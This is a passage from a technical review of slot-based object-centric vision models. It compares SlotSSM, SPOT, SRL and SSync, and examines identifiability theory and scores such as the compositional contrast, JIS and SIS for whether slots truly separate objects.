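SlotSSM predicted the bouncing balls with the lowest error of the models compared, slightly below SlotTransformer. The single-state models, including the split version, had much higher error, and RIMs fell in between. On Blinking Color Balls, SlotSSM beat the single-state model and the recurrent slot models at every sequence length. SlotTransformer did about as well up to 640 inputs, but needed too much memory for 1,280 or more.

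The CATER results are more mixed. The table shows how often each model's first choice was the right cell. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

| Model | No pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state model | 10.27% | 41.15% |
| SlotSSM | 25.64% | 54.73% |
| SlotTransformer | 41.09% | 49.21% |
| OC-SlotSSM | 61.58% | 69.27% |

Jiang and colleagues compared only OC-SlotSSM and SAVi++ on depth prediction. OC-SlotSSM's squared error was 16% to 21% lower, at 0.464 against 0.589 on first-person video, 0.653 against 0.804 on driving video and 1.180 against 1.412 on dance clips. The researchers stress that they chose the task to show how the slots divide real scenes, not to compete with specialised depth models.

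### Why better results don't show that object slots caused them

The comparison with the split model is the best controlled of these results, because the encoder and decoder stay the same and only the memory changes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that modularity in the memory is the most critical factor. But they matched the models by size, and slots that share weights get more memory for the same number of weights. In the Blinking Color Balls model, each of six slots has 64 entries. A linear map from 64 numbers to 64 numbers has 4,096 weights, and all six slots can use it, so it processes 384 numbers. A map that mixed 384 numbers freely would need 147,456 weights, or 36 times as many. A single-state model of the same size must therefore have a smaller state or restrict how its entries mix. Some of SlotSSM's advantage may come from sharing weights, which would have this benefit even if the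 slots divided the scene in some way unrelated to objects.

Accuracy on CATER also depends heavily on training. Pre-training raised the single-state model from 10.27% to 41.15%, well above SlotSSM without pre-training. So a model with one undivided memory can locate the snitch more often than a model with slots if only the first is pre-trained. SlotTransformer and SlotSSM both have slots, but SlotTransformer was more accurate without pre-training and SlotSSM was more accurate with it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SlotTransformer's direct access to all earlier frames makes the task easier to learn from scratch, while SlotSSM's memory makes better use of pre-training.

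Jiang and colleagues suggest that OC-SlotSSM's impressive lead on CATER might come from dividing the scene into objects. The result without pre-training can't be checked against a decoder map, because in that setting the model learns only to predict the snitch's cell and has no image decoder. It may have divided the video by object, or in some other way that was enough to follow the snitch.

The depth comparison comes closest to linking the two kinds of evidence, since the model with the apparently better maps also had the lower error. But it involves only two models, which differ in their recurrence as well as in their maps. Both have slots and competitive attention, so the comparison can't show what slots contribute. A more useful experiment would be to train one model with many different seeds, score each run's maps and check whether the runs with better maps also have lower error. Even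 a strong correlation could arise because a third factor, such as a favorable initialization, improved both.

### SlotSSM in a robot controller

Later work has used SlotSSM more than it has examined how its slots specialise. *Compositional Visual Reasoning with SlotSSMs* (Jiang, 2024), a workshop paper, reports improvements on long sequences and depth estimation. *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (Chung, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) is more informative. It introduces Embodied-SlotSSM, designed to give a robot a memory for individual objects. Such a memory matters when the current view isn't enough. For instance, a robot told to lift a bowl and put it back three times sees the same scene after each round, so it has to remember how many rounds it has done.

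Embodied-SlotSSM has 16 slots. Its encoder is ordinary Slot Attention, in which slots compete, and each frame starts from the previous frame's slots. An extra training loss rewards each slot for staying similar across nearby frames and for differing from other slots. The encoder and this loss both encourage slots to specialise before they reach the SlotSSM part, so we can't tell from this model whether SlotSSM's recurrence would have produced the same division by itself.

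Chung and colleagues illustrate the specialisation with pictures of the attention of two slots, one on the gripper and one on the bowl, as the robot lifts a bowl and puts it down. They conclude that the pictures indicate "the emergence of robust object permanence and tracking". The pictures show slot attention, so they are most likely encoder maps, and they come without scores. "Robust" is also hard to square with the model's results on LIBERO-Mem, their own benchmark. On the task in the pictures, the model completed 50% of the subgoals, the same as two of the three comparison models. It completed none on the two tasks that involve swapping identical-looking bowls, where tracking individual objects should matter most. These failures don't prove that the tracking broke down, because a robot can fail such a task for reasons unrelated to its slots, such as a poor grasp.

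Embodied-SlotSSM completed an average of 14.8% of the subgoals across all ten tasks, against 5.0% for the best comparison models. On an older benchmark that requires less memory, it succeeded 83.0% of the time, against 75.5% for a slot model that sees the last eight frames. However, the version that Chung and colleagues tested also receives a correct description of the current subgoal, such as "bowl 1 on plate 3", which they acknowledge the model doesn't work out for itself. This description shows how far the robot has got, which is much of what an object memory would otherwise have to supply.

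## When the encoder's map and the decoder's map disagree

The encoder's map and the decoder's map can assign the same region of a frame to different slots, because a slot may gather information from one place and be used by the decoder in another. Suppose a ball casts a shadow on the floor. The ball's slot may collect information from the shadow, which helps to locate the ball, while the decoder reconstructs the shadow from the floor's slot. The encoder map then assigns the shadow to the ball and the decoder map assigns it to the floor, and neither map is wrong. Other disagreements come from faults in one of the maps, and several training methods are designed to remove these disagreements.

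### Noise in one map, blur in the other

*From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles*, by Seong, Moon and Heo, describes how the two maps differ in video models built on pretrained image networks. The encoder map follows outlines closely but includes stray patches far from the object, because the network can produce similar features for distant parts of a frame. The decoder map has compact regions with blurred edges.

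They argue that each fault makes the other worse. Stray patches mix information about several things in one slot, so the slots don't fully determine what belongs at a given position, and the prediction that minimises squared error is an average. Suppose that, given what the slots contain, a feature near an edge is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while predicting 1 has an expected squared error of 0.30, so the decoder learns a soft edge. The encoder learns from the same reconstruction error, which now contains little information about where the sharp edge should be.

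Moon and Heo later measured both faults on MOVi-C, partway through training and just before their own method began to act on the maps. The encoder map had about 41 connected pieces per frame and the decoder map 13, while the true outlines had about 6. The decoder's regions spilled past their objects by an average of 94,000 pixels per 24-frame video, and the encoder's by 75,000. These two averages may come from somewhat different objects, because they cover only slots that contained at least 75% of their object, but the description of the two maps still seems right.

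The evidence for a vicious cycle is weaker. Seong and colleagues show two videos in which the maps of an existing model, SlotContrast, stay poor or get worse during training. In one, objects that were separate early on later merge. They also trained SlotContrast with absolute error, which in the example above would favour predicting 1 instead of 0.7. FG-ARI rose from about 70 to 73, but mBO fell from about 32 to 28, and the maps had more irregular noise. The choice of loss clearly affects the faults, but squared error can't fully explain them.

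SlotContrast is the baseline for most of this work. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) introduced it as a reconstruction model with one extra loss, which pulls each slot towards the same object's slot in the next frame and pushes it away from the other slots. Neither this loss nor the reconstruction loss compares the encoder map with the decoder map.

### Training the encoder on the decoder's map

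If one map is better, a model can learn from it. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports that decoder maps beat encoder maps on every task tested with COCO photographs. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues found the same and built SPOT's second training stage on it:

1. Train a model on reconstruction alone. This model is the teacher.
2. Label each patch with the slot that the teacher's decoder weights most there.
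3. Start a new model, the student, and pair its slots with the teacher's so that their regions overlap as much as possible. Slot numbers don't correspond between models, so the labels would otherwise be meaningless.
4. Train the student on reconstruction plus a penalty that is high when its encoder gives little weight to the paired slot.

With n patches, and aᵢ for the student's encoder weight on the paired slot at patch i, the penalty is

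L_att = −(1/n) Σᵢ log aᵢ

The penalty is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.9. SPOT multiplies the penalty by 0.005 before adding it to the reconstruction loss.

The table gives the scores of both maps. "Varied order" means that the decoder trained on nine patch orders instead of one.

| Training | mBO, encoder | mBO, decoder | FG-ARI, encoder | FG-ARI, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
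| COCO, reconstruction only | 30.0 | 32.0 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| COCO, with distillation | 33.2 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 22.5 |
| COCO, with distillation and varied order | 33.7 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| MOVi-C, reconstruction only | 42.8 | 45.3 | 55.4 | 50.6 |

The decoder map is not always better. On MOVi-C, which map is better depends on the score used. On COCO, distillation with a single patch order improved the encoder map but made the decoder map worse. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues attribute this to a decoder that makes too little use of the slots and relies on preceding patches. A researcher who looked only at that model's decoder map would have wrongly concluded that distillation had made the division of the image worse.

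Distillation alone also did little to improve the decoder map. With varied patch orders and a frozen image network, mBO fell from 32.7 before the second stage to 32.4 after it. It reached 34.7 only when part of the image network was also trained. The main benefit of distillation seems to be that it makes this fine-tuning safe.

Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) introduced *MUFASA*, which runs Slot Attention on several layers of the image network and merges the resulting slots. When they added it to SPOT, they found that the encoder maps were better and distilled from those instead of the decoder maps. The best source for distillation therefore depends on the model, and it's worth comparing both maps before choosing one.

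Their results also show a problem with a common way of reporting scores. Bock and colleagues score both maps and report the higher number for each measure. They list SPOT on COCO with an mBO of 34.7 and an FG-ARI of 37.8, but the mBO comes from the decoder map and the FG-ARI from the encoder map, so neither map achieved both scores.

### Aligning the maps in both directions

Seong and colleagues' method, Synergistic Representation Learning (SRL), uses each map to correct the other. It starts from SlotContrast and adds three losses at different times.

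During the first 10% of training, SRL discourages redundant slots. It finds the two most similar slots, picks the one whose attention is closer to uniform, and pushes that slot's attention further towards uniform. It does this for half of the slots, so they give up regions that other slots already cover. The model then trains on SlotContrast's own losses until 20% of training is complete.

After that, SRL labels every patch twice, once from each map, and compares patches across all frames of the clip. To sharpen the decoder, it takes the decoder's output feature at patch i and measures its similarity sᵢⱼ to the image network's feature at each patch j. Let Q be the other patches with the same encoder label as patch i, and N all remaining patches. The loss is

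Lᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σ_{j in Q or N} exp(sᵢⱼ)] − (1/|Q|) Σ_{q in Q} log [exp(sᵢ_q) / Σ_{j in N} exp(sᵢⱼ)]

The first term makes the decoder's output at each position resemble the correct feature for that position more than any other feature. The second makes it resemble patches with the same encoder label more than patches with different labels. If a blurred decoder region extends past a ball onto the floor, the floor patches still have a different encoder label from the ball, so the loss pushes their features away from the ball's.

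The encoder's loss has the same form but uses different groups. The closest group contains the patches whose pretrained features are most similar to the anchor's, and the middle group contains patches with the same decoder label. A stray patch on the far side of the frame usually has a different decoder label, so the loss pushes it away from the anchor.

On MOVi-C, the complete method raised FG-ARI from 70.8 to 74.3 and mBO from 31.4 to 34.5. Without the early penalty on redundant slots, the two alignment losses gave an mBO of 35.1 but left FG-ARI at 70.7. Alignment therefore explains the better outlines, but keeping objects whole also required the early penalty. Seong and colleagues don't report a model with that penalty alone, so we can't tell how much of the FG-ARI gain it would produce without alignment.

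They also show failures in which noise from the encoder spreads to the decoder map and stays there. This is a risk when every patch in one map, including the wrong ones, helps to train the other.

### Using each map where it is more reliable

Moon and Heo's Selective Synergistic Learning (SSync) uses encoder labels only at boundaries and decoder labels only in interiors, to avoid spreading errors. It takes effect after 30% of training.

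The model labels each patch with the highest-weighted slot in each map, then compares the label with those of up to ten neighbours: the eight surrounding patches in the same frame and the patches at the same position in the previous and next frames. A patch counts as a boundary if at least two neighbours have a different encoder label and at least one has the same label, which excludes isolated noise. A patch counts as interior if all its neighbours have the same decoder label.

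At boundary patches, SSync trains the decoder's weights to match the encoder's label. Suppose the decoder gives three slots weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at the edge of a ball, and the encoder's label is the second slot. The target is (0, 1, 0), and the loss is

0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62

At interior patches, the same loss trains the encoder's weights to match the decoder's label.

If two slots share one object, these labels would teach the model to keep the object split. SSync therefore merges labels before it chooses the patches. For each slot, it marks the patches where the encoder weight is above that slot's average. It links two slots if the IoU of their marked regions is above a threshold, which is 0.7 on MOVi-C. All slots in a linked group take the label of the largest one. If slot 1 is linked to slot 2 and slot 2 to slot 3, all three merge, even if slots 1 and 3 overlap too little to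 be linked directly. This helps when an object is split across several slots, but it could also join two objects through a slot that covers parts of both.

The table gives FG-ARI first and mBO second.

| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 69.3 / 32.7 | 82.9 / 29.2 | 38.0 / 33.7 |
| SRL | 74.3 / 34.5 | 81.9 / 29.3 | 42.9 / 35.6 |
| SSync | 79.4 / 39.5 | 84.0 / 34.8 | 42.6 / 38.7 |

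SSync has the best mBO on all three datasets and needs much less memory than SRL because it doesn't compare every pair of patches. On MOVi-C, the boundary and interior losses together raised FG-ARI from 69.0 to 77.1 and mBO from 30.6 to 38.0, and merging added the rest of the improvement.

Moon and Heo also reversed the roles, so that the decoder supplied labels at boundaries and the encoder supplied them in interiors. FG-ARI fell to 67.6, slightly below the baseline, which they take as confirmation that each map is reliable where they say it is. However, mBO was 37.6, almost as high as with the original roles. The choice of which map labels which region clearly matters for keeping objects whole, but most of the mBO gain seems to come from something both versions share, perhaps just training the maps towards firm labels.

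A model's maps can improve more than its slots do. Moon and Heo froze the trained models, taught a separate network to predict future slots, and scored the maps decoded from its predictions. On MOVi-C, SSync's mBO was 29.0 and SlotContrast's was 26.1. That 2.9-point lead is much smaller than the 6.8-point lead on frames the models had seen, and some of it may still come from the sharper decoder.

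### How closely the maps agree

Moon and Heo compared the argmax versions of the two maps with each other, without using the true objects. They don't name the dataset for this comparison, although their measurements of noise and blur come from MOVi-C.

| Model | ARI between maps | Overlap, encoder to decoder | Overlap, decoder to encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 73.0 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| SRL | 77.6 | 65.4 | 60.8 |
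| SSync | 85.7 | 72.2 | 68.6 |

The overlap columns use mBO, with one map in place of the true outlines. The score depends on which map is used this way, because each of that map's regions counts equally, however small. Suppose one map gives all eight patches of an image to slot A, while the other gives six to A and one each to B and C. The best overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, when averaged over the first map's single region, but (6/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) / 3, or 0.33, when averaged over the second map's three regions. SRL raised the ARI and one of the overlaps but lowered the other by about two points, so its maps became more alike by some measures but not all.

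SlotContrast's 73.0 is in one way the most informative figure in the table, because the model wasn't trained to make its maps agree. SSync's loss does train for agreement, so its 85.7 partly measures how well that training worked. A model could fully satisfy such a loss by dividing every frame into the same four quarters in both maps. SSync evidently didn't do this, but we know that only from its scores against the true objects, since the agreement score can't rule it out.

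Even when the model isn't trained to make the two maps agree, their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. The decoder can use only what the slots contain, and the encoder and decoder learn from the same reconstruction error. If the image network gives a horse and its rider similar features, both maps may put them in one region.

### Comparing the maps in practice

A researcher should compute both maps for the same frames, bring them to the same resolution and report how far they agree. ARI alone can miss disagreements because it ignores slot numbers. If the left ball is in slot 1 and the right ball in slot 2 in the encoder map, and the only difference in the decoder map is that they are swapped, the ARI is still 1. Slot numbers normally correspond within one model, so the share of positions with the same slot in both maps is a useful second figure. A picture showing where the maps differ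 is even more useful.

Some differences come from how the maps are compared. In a model that predicts the next frame, the decoder map is for a later frame than the encoder map. If a ball four patches wide moves one patch sideways, its two regions have an IoU of only 3/5 even if the model is perfect. The decoder map should therefore be compared with the encoder map of the frame it predicts, which is available once the model has received that frame.

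Plain SlotSSM's encoder maps need extra care because the weights sum to one over positions, not over slots. A slot that attends evenly to 100 patches of a large ball gives each a weight of 0.01. If another slot gives 20 of those patches a weight of 0.02 each, an argmax map would assign them to the second slot, even though most of its attention is elsewhere. Showing each slot's weights separately avoids this.

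Plain backgrounds also produce many disagreements between the maps that mean little. Locatello and colleagues found that Slot Attention typically spreads a uniform background across all slots, so tiny differences in weight can decide the label there. It helps to report agreement separately for objects and background, and to check whether the winning slot has a clear lead in both maps.

Neither map is correct by default, so the remaining differences need interpretation. The encoder map doesn't show what a slot already held from earlier frames, and the decoder map doesn't show information in the slot that the decoder doesn't use. A thin band of disagreement around an object usually suggests blur, and scattered patches usually suggest noise, although a patch on a shadow may be a real source of information.

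When a whole object belongs to different slots in the two maps, later layers may have corrected a mistake by the encoder. For example, if plain SlotSSM's encoder assigns identical balls to slots by position and later layers correct this, the decoder map will follow the balls while the encoder map follows the positions. A loss that forced the two maps to agree would penalise the model for this correction.

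## Testing whether a region depends on one slot and a slot holds one object

Even where the encoder and decoder maps agree, a region in one colour may depend on several slots, and a slot may hold information about several objects. A researcher can test for dependence by computing how much each pixel changes when a slot changes slightly, and can test a slot's contents by training a small model, called a probe, to read the properties of different objects from it. A slot-based model can pass one test and fail the other.

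### When a model must separate objects

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which a model trained without labels must give each object its own slot. They assume that every image comes from K true slots, each with M numbers describing one object. An unknown function, the generator, turns these numbers into pixels, and different numbers always give different images.

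The generator must have two properties. It is compositional if each pixel depends on at most one slot. With Iₖ(z) for the set of pixels that have a non-zero derivative with respect to slot k in scene z, the condition is

Iₖ(z) ∩ Iⱼ(z) = ∅ whenever k ≠ j

The sets can differ between scenes, since a ball can be anywhere in the window.

A compositional generator could still use one slot to draw two unrelated things. Irreducibility rules this out by requiring the pixels of an object to share information. Here, the rank of a group of pixels is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the slots can change them. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups, P and Q, irreducibility requires

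rank(P) + rank(Q) > rank(P and Q together)

Suppose a slot has two numbers, a and b, and draws three pixels. If two pixels have the value a and the third has the value b, separating the third from the others gives two groups of rank 1. These ranks add up to 2, which is also the rank of all three pixels together, so the slot draws two independent things. If the pixels have the values a, b and a + b, any division into two groups gives ranks of 1 and 2. These add up to 3, but the rank of all three pixels together is still 2, so the pixels count as one object.

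The goal is slot identifiability. A model has it if each true slot zₖ corresponds to exactly one slot ẑⱼ in the model, with

ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

for some smooth, invertible function hₖ. The model can record a ball's position in any units it likes, but that slot must contain everything about its own ball and nothing about the others.

Under the theorem, a model has slot identifiability if the generator is compositional and irreducible, the model reconstructs every image perfectly, and its decoder is compositional. The model's slots must also have the same size as the true ones. Objects may be correlated, as cups and tables are, as long as every combination remains possible.

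### Why the proof depends on capacity

Suppose one slot draws pixels from both ball A and ball B. The slot has M numbers, so the pixels it draws have rank at most M. If it drew all of ball A, those pixels alone would have rank M, and the pixels from ball B would raise the rank above M. The slot can therefore draw only part of ball A, and other slots must draw the rest.

Irreducibility rules this out too. It means that the ranks of the two parts of ball A add up to more than M. In a compositional decoder the parts would depend on different slots, so the rank of the whole ball would equal that sum. But ball A is described by only M numbers, so the rank of its pixels can't exceed M. In the example with pixels a, b and a + b, dividing the object between two slots would take three independent numbers, but the object has only two. Each slot must therefore draw one object, and a few further steps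 show that the slot's contents depend on that object alone.

The original theorem assumes that training covers all combinations of objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) extends it to certain training sets that show every state of each object but not every combination. Separating the objects in combinations outside the training set also requires, in their proof, a decoder that adds up separate images of the slots and an encoder that recovers the right slots from new combinations as well.

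### Where the assumptions fail

A pixel that shows a red cylinder reflected in a metal cube depends on both objects, so the generator isn't compositional. Translucent objects cause the same problem, as do pixels on the border where one ball partly hides another. Brady and colleagues acknowledge all three cases. They also point out that swapping two exchangeable slots leaves the image unchanged, which breaks the assumption that different numbers give different images.

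Alpha-mixing decoders don't meet the conditions exactly either, because a softmax never gives a slot a weight of zero. In *Meta-probabilistic Modeling*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call these decoders additive and attribute their popularity partly to the theoretical guarantees for additive models. But the softmax lets a change in one slot affect what another contributes, which can't happen in a strictly additive decoder, so the guarantees apply only approximately. Zhang and Wang evaluate their image model with ARI and pictures, neither of which shows how good the approximation is.

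Surplus capacity is the most serious problem. Most slot models use vectors far longer than their objects require, but the proof works only if slots have no spare capacity. Suppose five numbers describe a ball and each slot has 16. A slot could describe its own ball in five numbers and store copies of two other balls in ten more. If the decoder ignored the copies, every pixel would still depend on one slot and the reconstruction could be perfect, but the slot would hold three balls.

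### The compositional contrast

To measure how far a decoder is from being compositional, Brady and colleagues multiply the sizes of each pixel's derivatives for every pair of slots and add up the products:

C = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

where fₙ is the value of pixel n. They call this the compositional contrast. It is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot.

Suppose that three slots each hold a single number, and that two pixels have these derivatives:

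| Pixel | Slot A | Slot B | Slot C | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 |

The contrast is 0.8, and all of it comes from the second pixel. A map that coloured each pixel by its largest derivative would show both pixels in slot A's colour.

The contrast also depends on scale. Halving every derivative would reduce it to 0.2, even though the slots would still share the second pixel in the same proportions. When comparing image models, Brady and colleagues therefore divide each derivative by the pixel's average derivative over the slots. This alone would make a black background pixel with tiny derivatives count as much as a pixel on an object, so they also weight each pixel by its average derivative.

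They tested the theory on artificial data that met its main conditions, with two, three or five slots of three numbers each. They trained 180 models with different weights on the contrast, including zero. Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true slots well, while models with high contrast did worse. Training image models this way is much harder, because the contrast is made of derivatives, and reducing it requires second derivatives of a large network.

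### Interaction Asymmetry

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the rule that each pixel depends on one slot. Its principle is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, the front half of a car can't move without the back half, whereas a cylinder's reflection in a cube changes the cube's appearance but not its structure.

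They define the complexity of an interaction through derivatives. Two slots have no interaction if they affect different pixels. They have at most a first-order interaction if they can affect the same pixel but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other, as in a + b. At second order, the pixel can also contain products such as a × b. For a given order n, the principle requires that different slots interact at order n at most, and that no slot can be split into two parts whose interaction stays within that limit. The 2023 theory is the case with n = 0. They proved that objects can be separated for n up to 2, under some further technical conditions.

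The theory suggests limiting both the interaction between slots and their total capacity. For the interaction, they add a penalty on the decoder's cross-attention weights:

L_interact = Σᵢ Σⱼ<ₖ Aᵢⱼ Aᵢₖ

where Aᵢₖ is the weight of slot k at position i. Weights of (1, 0, 0) add nothing to the penalty, (0.9, 0.1, 0) add 0.09 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) add 0.25. This has the same form as the compositional contrast but is cheap to compute, because the decoder has already produced the weights. With several heads and layers, the researchers add up the weights before multiplying. Two heads that each put all their weight on a different slot therefore incur a penalty, although neither would on its own.

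For capacity, they use the penalty of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model whose encoder gives each number in a slot as a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. With the usual choice of reference distribution, the penalty for one number is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number that doesn't depend on the image can have μ = 0 and σ = 1, which adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8. An unused copy of another ball would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should remove it. A model could in principle also save capacity by putting all the objects in one large slot, but the researchers did not see this.

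### J-ARI and JIS

The matrix of all the derivatives of a decoder's output is its Jacobian. *Interaction Asymmetry* uses it for two scores, which here run from 0 to 100:

- J-ARI (Jacobian ARI) labels each pixel with the slot that has the largest total of absolute derivatives there, then compares these labels with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index.
- JIS (Jacobian interaction score) rescales the derivative totals at each pixel so that they add up to one over the slots, takes the largest share and averages it over the pixels.

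In the two-pixel example, slot A accounts for all of the first pixel's derivatives and 59% (1/1.7) of the second's, so the JIS is about 79. With seven slots, the JIS would be 100 if each pixel depended on only one slot and about 14 if each depended equally on all seven.

The researchers compared models on two datasets. Sprites has two to four flat shapes on a black background, with few overlaps. CLEVR6 has up to six rendered 3D objects that cast shadows and reflect one another. The "Transformer" encoder in the table uses ordinary attention instead of Slot Attention. Each score is the average of three training runs.

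| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites, J-ARI | Sprites, JIS | CLEVR6, J-ARI | CLEVR6, JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, spatial broadcast | None | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer | None | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, Transformer | None | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, Transformer | Attention | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, Transformer | Capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
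| Transformer, Transformer | Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

### Good maps of pixels that depend on several slots

Replacing the spatial broadcast decoder with a Transformer hardly changed Slot Attention's J-ARI on CLEVR6 but lowered its JIS by 32 points. On Sprites, the Transformer version had a slightly higher J-ARI, but its JIS was 18 points lower. J-ARI depends only on which slot influences each pixel most, so it can be nearly perfect even if other slots have almost as much influence.

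An attention map can hide this too. For one cross-attention layer with a single head, the derivation in *Interaction Asymmetry* implies that a small change in slot k changes the output yᵢ at position i by

Δyᵢ = Aᵢₖ [Δvₖ + (vₖ − yᵢ) Δmᵢₖ]

where vₖ is the slot's value vector and mᵢₖ is its attention score. The slot can affect the output through its value or by shifting attention towards or away from itself. If its weight is exactly zero, so is its effect. Otherwise, the effect depends on the terms in brackets as well as the weight.

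Suppose slots A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 at some position, and a small change of fixed size alters A's value by 1 and B's by 4. Ignoring the effect on the scores, the output changes by 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. Slot A is larger on both measures, so an attention map and a derivative map would both show A's colour. But B accounts for 31% of the dependence, about three times its share of the attention. If every position on a ball were like this, the map of the ball would be perfect, but its JIS would be only 69.

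The bouncing-ball maps of Jiang and colleagues come from a Transformer decoder, so the CLEVR6 results suggest that other slots could still have considerable influence on a ball's region even if one slot has the highest attention weight throughout it. Computing a JIS on the same frames would measure that influence.

### What the penalties achieved

The attention penalty alone raised the JIS on Sprites from 57.0 to 73.8, but improved J-ARI by less than the variation between runs. On CLEVR6, both scores were lower than without any penalty. The drop in JIS is small enough to be due to chance. J-ARI fell from 92.7 to 79.2, but its standard deviation was 10.4 points, so three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

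One likely reason is that the penalty rewards any arrangement in which each position attends to a single slot. Dividing the scene into stripes would satisfy it, and so would using one slot to draw the whole scene. The theory gives a reason to expect slots to divide the scene by object only if their capacity is also limited.

The capacity penalty alone produced most of the improvement. It also reduced attention overlap during training, although the loss did not directly penalize overlap. Adding the attention penalty raised JIS on CLEVR6 from 80.3 to 83.8 and left J-ARI unchanged. The researchers chose which models to test by their J-ARI and JIS on separate validation images, so the table shows how well these models perform when true object outlines are available for model selection.

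A higher JIS isn't always better, because a pixel in a reflection between objects should depend on two slots. The spatial broadcast decoder had the highest JIS on CLEVR6 but failed to draw these reflections, while the Transformer with both penalties did draw them. The average JIS doesn't separate the remaining dependence that comes from reflections from the dependence that is unnecessary. Since a rendering program can mark the reflections, a researcher could score those pixels separately. The shapes in Sprites hardly interact, so interactions don't justify the remaining dependence there.

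### Computing and interpreting the derivatives

For a video model, the researcher should take derivatives with respect to the slots that the decoder reads for the frame being tested, because derivatives with respect to earlier slots would also include the exchange of information in the recurrent core. In an autoregressive decoder, the researcher should hold the preceding patches fixed.

The computation is manageable for evaluation. The CLEVR6 models have seven slots of 64 numbers each and produce 128 by 128 pixel images in three colours. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows the effect of one input number on all outputs at once, needs 448 passes per image, compared with 49,152 for working backwards from each output separately.

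Derivatives describe only the effects of small changes. If a ball is on the left of the window, small changes to its slot have almost no effect on pixels at the far right, but a large enough change would move the ball there. *MOSAIC* (2026), a study of models for scientific time series, similarly notes that when a decoder mixes its inputs freely, an input can have derivatives near zero at most points and still influence an output. *MOSAIC* instead uses a decoder that adds up a separate function of each input, and measures the difference between the output when the input is +1 and when it is −1. This covers a larger range, but it would miss the input's effect on an output equal to the input squared, which is the same at both values.

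The scale of the slots also affects the derivatives. If one slot's vector became ten times longer and the decoder divided it by ten, every image would stay the same, but the derivatives for that slot would shrink to a tenth. Slots that share a format and weights are less likely to differ in scale. A researcher can check by multiplying each derivative by how much the corresponding number in the slot's vector typically varies across frames.

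The equivalent test for the encoder, checking whether each slot responds only to pixels on its own object, may be unreliable because a slot could respond to pixels all over the frame and still hold just one object. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an image has far more pixels than underlying properties, an encoder that recovers the objects correctly can have almost any first and second derivatives at a given image. This is because most small changes to the pixels don't produce another possible image, and a correct encoder can respond to those changes in any way.

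### What a slot reveals about a second object

Decoder derivatives can't detect information that the decoder ignores. To find it, researchers freeze the slot model and train a probe to predict an object's properties from one slot. For numerical properties such as position, they usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average value.

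In their 2023 paper, Brady and colleagues combine two such measurements in the slot identifiability score (SIS):

SIS = S₁ − S₂

S₁ measures how well a slot predicts its own object, and S₂ how well it predicts the next most predictable one. They average the result over the slots. Three invented cases show why it is worth reporting both parts:

| Contents of the slot | S₁ | S₂ | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
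| Its own ball, in detail | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Its own ball and a second one, in detail | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A little about its own ball only | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The last two slots have the same SIS but opposite faults.

S₂ can be above zero even for perfect slots, because the procedure for matching slots to objects may find chance relationships. On images, Brady and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on the true object properties and rescale both parts. If the true properties give an S₂ of 0.2, measured values of 0.9 and 0.4 become

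(0.9 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.875 and (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25

so the SIS is 0.625 instead of 0.5.

### Leakage in Spriteworld

Brady and colleagues applied the score to three kinds of model trained on 90,000 images from Spriteworld, a program that draws simple shapes. Each image had two to four objects, described by size, colour, shape and two coordinates. The models were Slot Attention, an older slot model called MONet, and an autoencoder that decodes each slot separately and combines the images with masks. Each model had four slots of 16 numbers, so the slots held 64 numbers in total, while describing a scene took at most 20.

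Models with lower reconstruction error and lower contrast generally had a higher SIS. The contrast also fell during training in all three kinds of model, although none had it in the training objective. This is encouraging for the theory, since the slots were larger than the theory allows. Something in the design of these models seems to push each pixel towards depending on one slot.

But information about other objects remained in the slots. S₂ stayed above zero in every kind of model, even where S₁ was high, and was less closely related to the contrast than S₁. Brady and colleagues suggest that the models used their spare capacity to store information about several objects, and that the decoder presumably ignored the extra information. The contrast was low but not zero, so the decoder may have used some of it. They did not train the same models with smaller slots, which would have tested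 directly whether spare capacity was the cause.

*Interaction Asymmetry* reports only decoder scores for its capacity penalty, so it doesn't fill this gap. The researchers tried the SIS on CLEVR6 but dropped it because the results were inconsistent, probably due to unstable matching of slots to objects. Their results show that limiting capacity makes pixels depend on fewer slots, but it is still unknown whether it also removes the hidden copies.

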